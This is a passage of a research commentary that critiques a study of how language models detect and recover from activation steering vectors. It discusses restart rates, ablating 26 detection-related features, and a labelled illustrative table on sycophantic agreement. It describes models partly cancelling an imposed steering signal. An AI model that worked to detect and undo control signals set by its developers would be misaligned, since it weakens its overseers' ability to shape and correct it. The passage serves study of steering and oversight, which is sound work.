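The researchers conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the recovery and that something else explains the rest. However, the comparison may favour the last row. The paper defines an episode of resistance as one in which the answer improved, so the researchers selected that row's text partly for its success, but did not select the continuations in the second row this way. A fairer comparison would take the first words of each correction, generate several fresh continuations under steering, and score all of them.

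The researchers found 26 features whose activity differed between matched and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Disabling random features with similar activity instead gave a recovery rate of 4.2%. First attempts scored about the same either way. This is some evidence that the 26 features contribute to restarts, but most restarts still happened when they were set to zero.

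### Whether noticing a signal defeats it

A steering vector can keep controlling a model's output after the model reports it, and a model can recover from a vector without ever reporting it. High detection rates are therefore not evidence that steering will fail. Comparing trials where the model detected the vector with trials where it didn't would not show whether detection weakens steering, because stronger steering tends to increase both detection and the effect on the output.

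The developer should instead disable the features involved in detection or correction and check whether the signal gets stronger. The example below illustrates this test with made-up figures for agreement with false claims.

| | Signal off | Signal on | Effect of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction features intact | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Correction features disabled | 40% | 18% | −22 points |

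Here the model's own correction cancels 7 of the 22 points, about a third of the effect. The column with the signal off is necessary because disabling the features might change agreement by itself. A third row with random features disabled would show whether the choice of features matters. McKenzie and colleagues ran much of this experiment, with recovery as the outcome. By their figures, the 26 features account for about one recovered answer in 100, a small loss for most signals.

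If a model restarts halfway through an answer, the signal is strong in the first paragraph and weak in the last. A multiple-choice test that reads one token would miss this recovery, but scoring the beginning and end of long answers separately would reveal it.

The result may not extend to a sycophancy signal, since McKenzie and colleagues used irrelevant topics and leave safety-relevant steering as an open question. Their explanation gives some reason to expect less resistance. If models restart mainly because they read text that does not fit the question, they would find little to correct in a reply that correctly rejects a false claim, and more in one that rejects a true claim. Self-correction could then remove some of the signal's errors while leaving its intended effect in place, so a developer would want to measure the two separately before trying to suppress self-correction.
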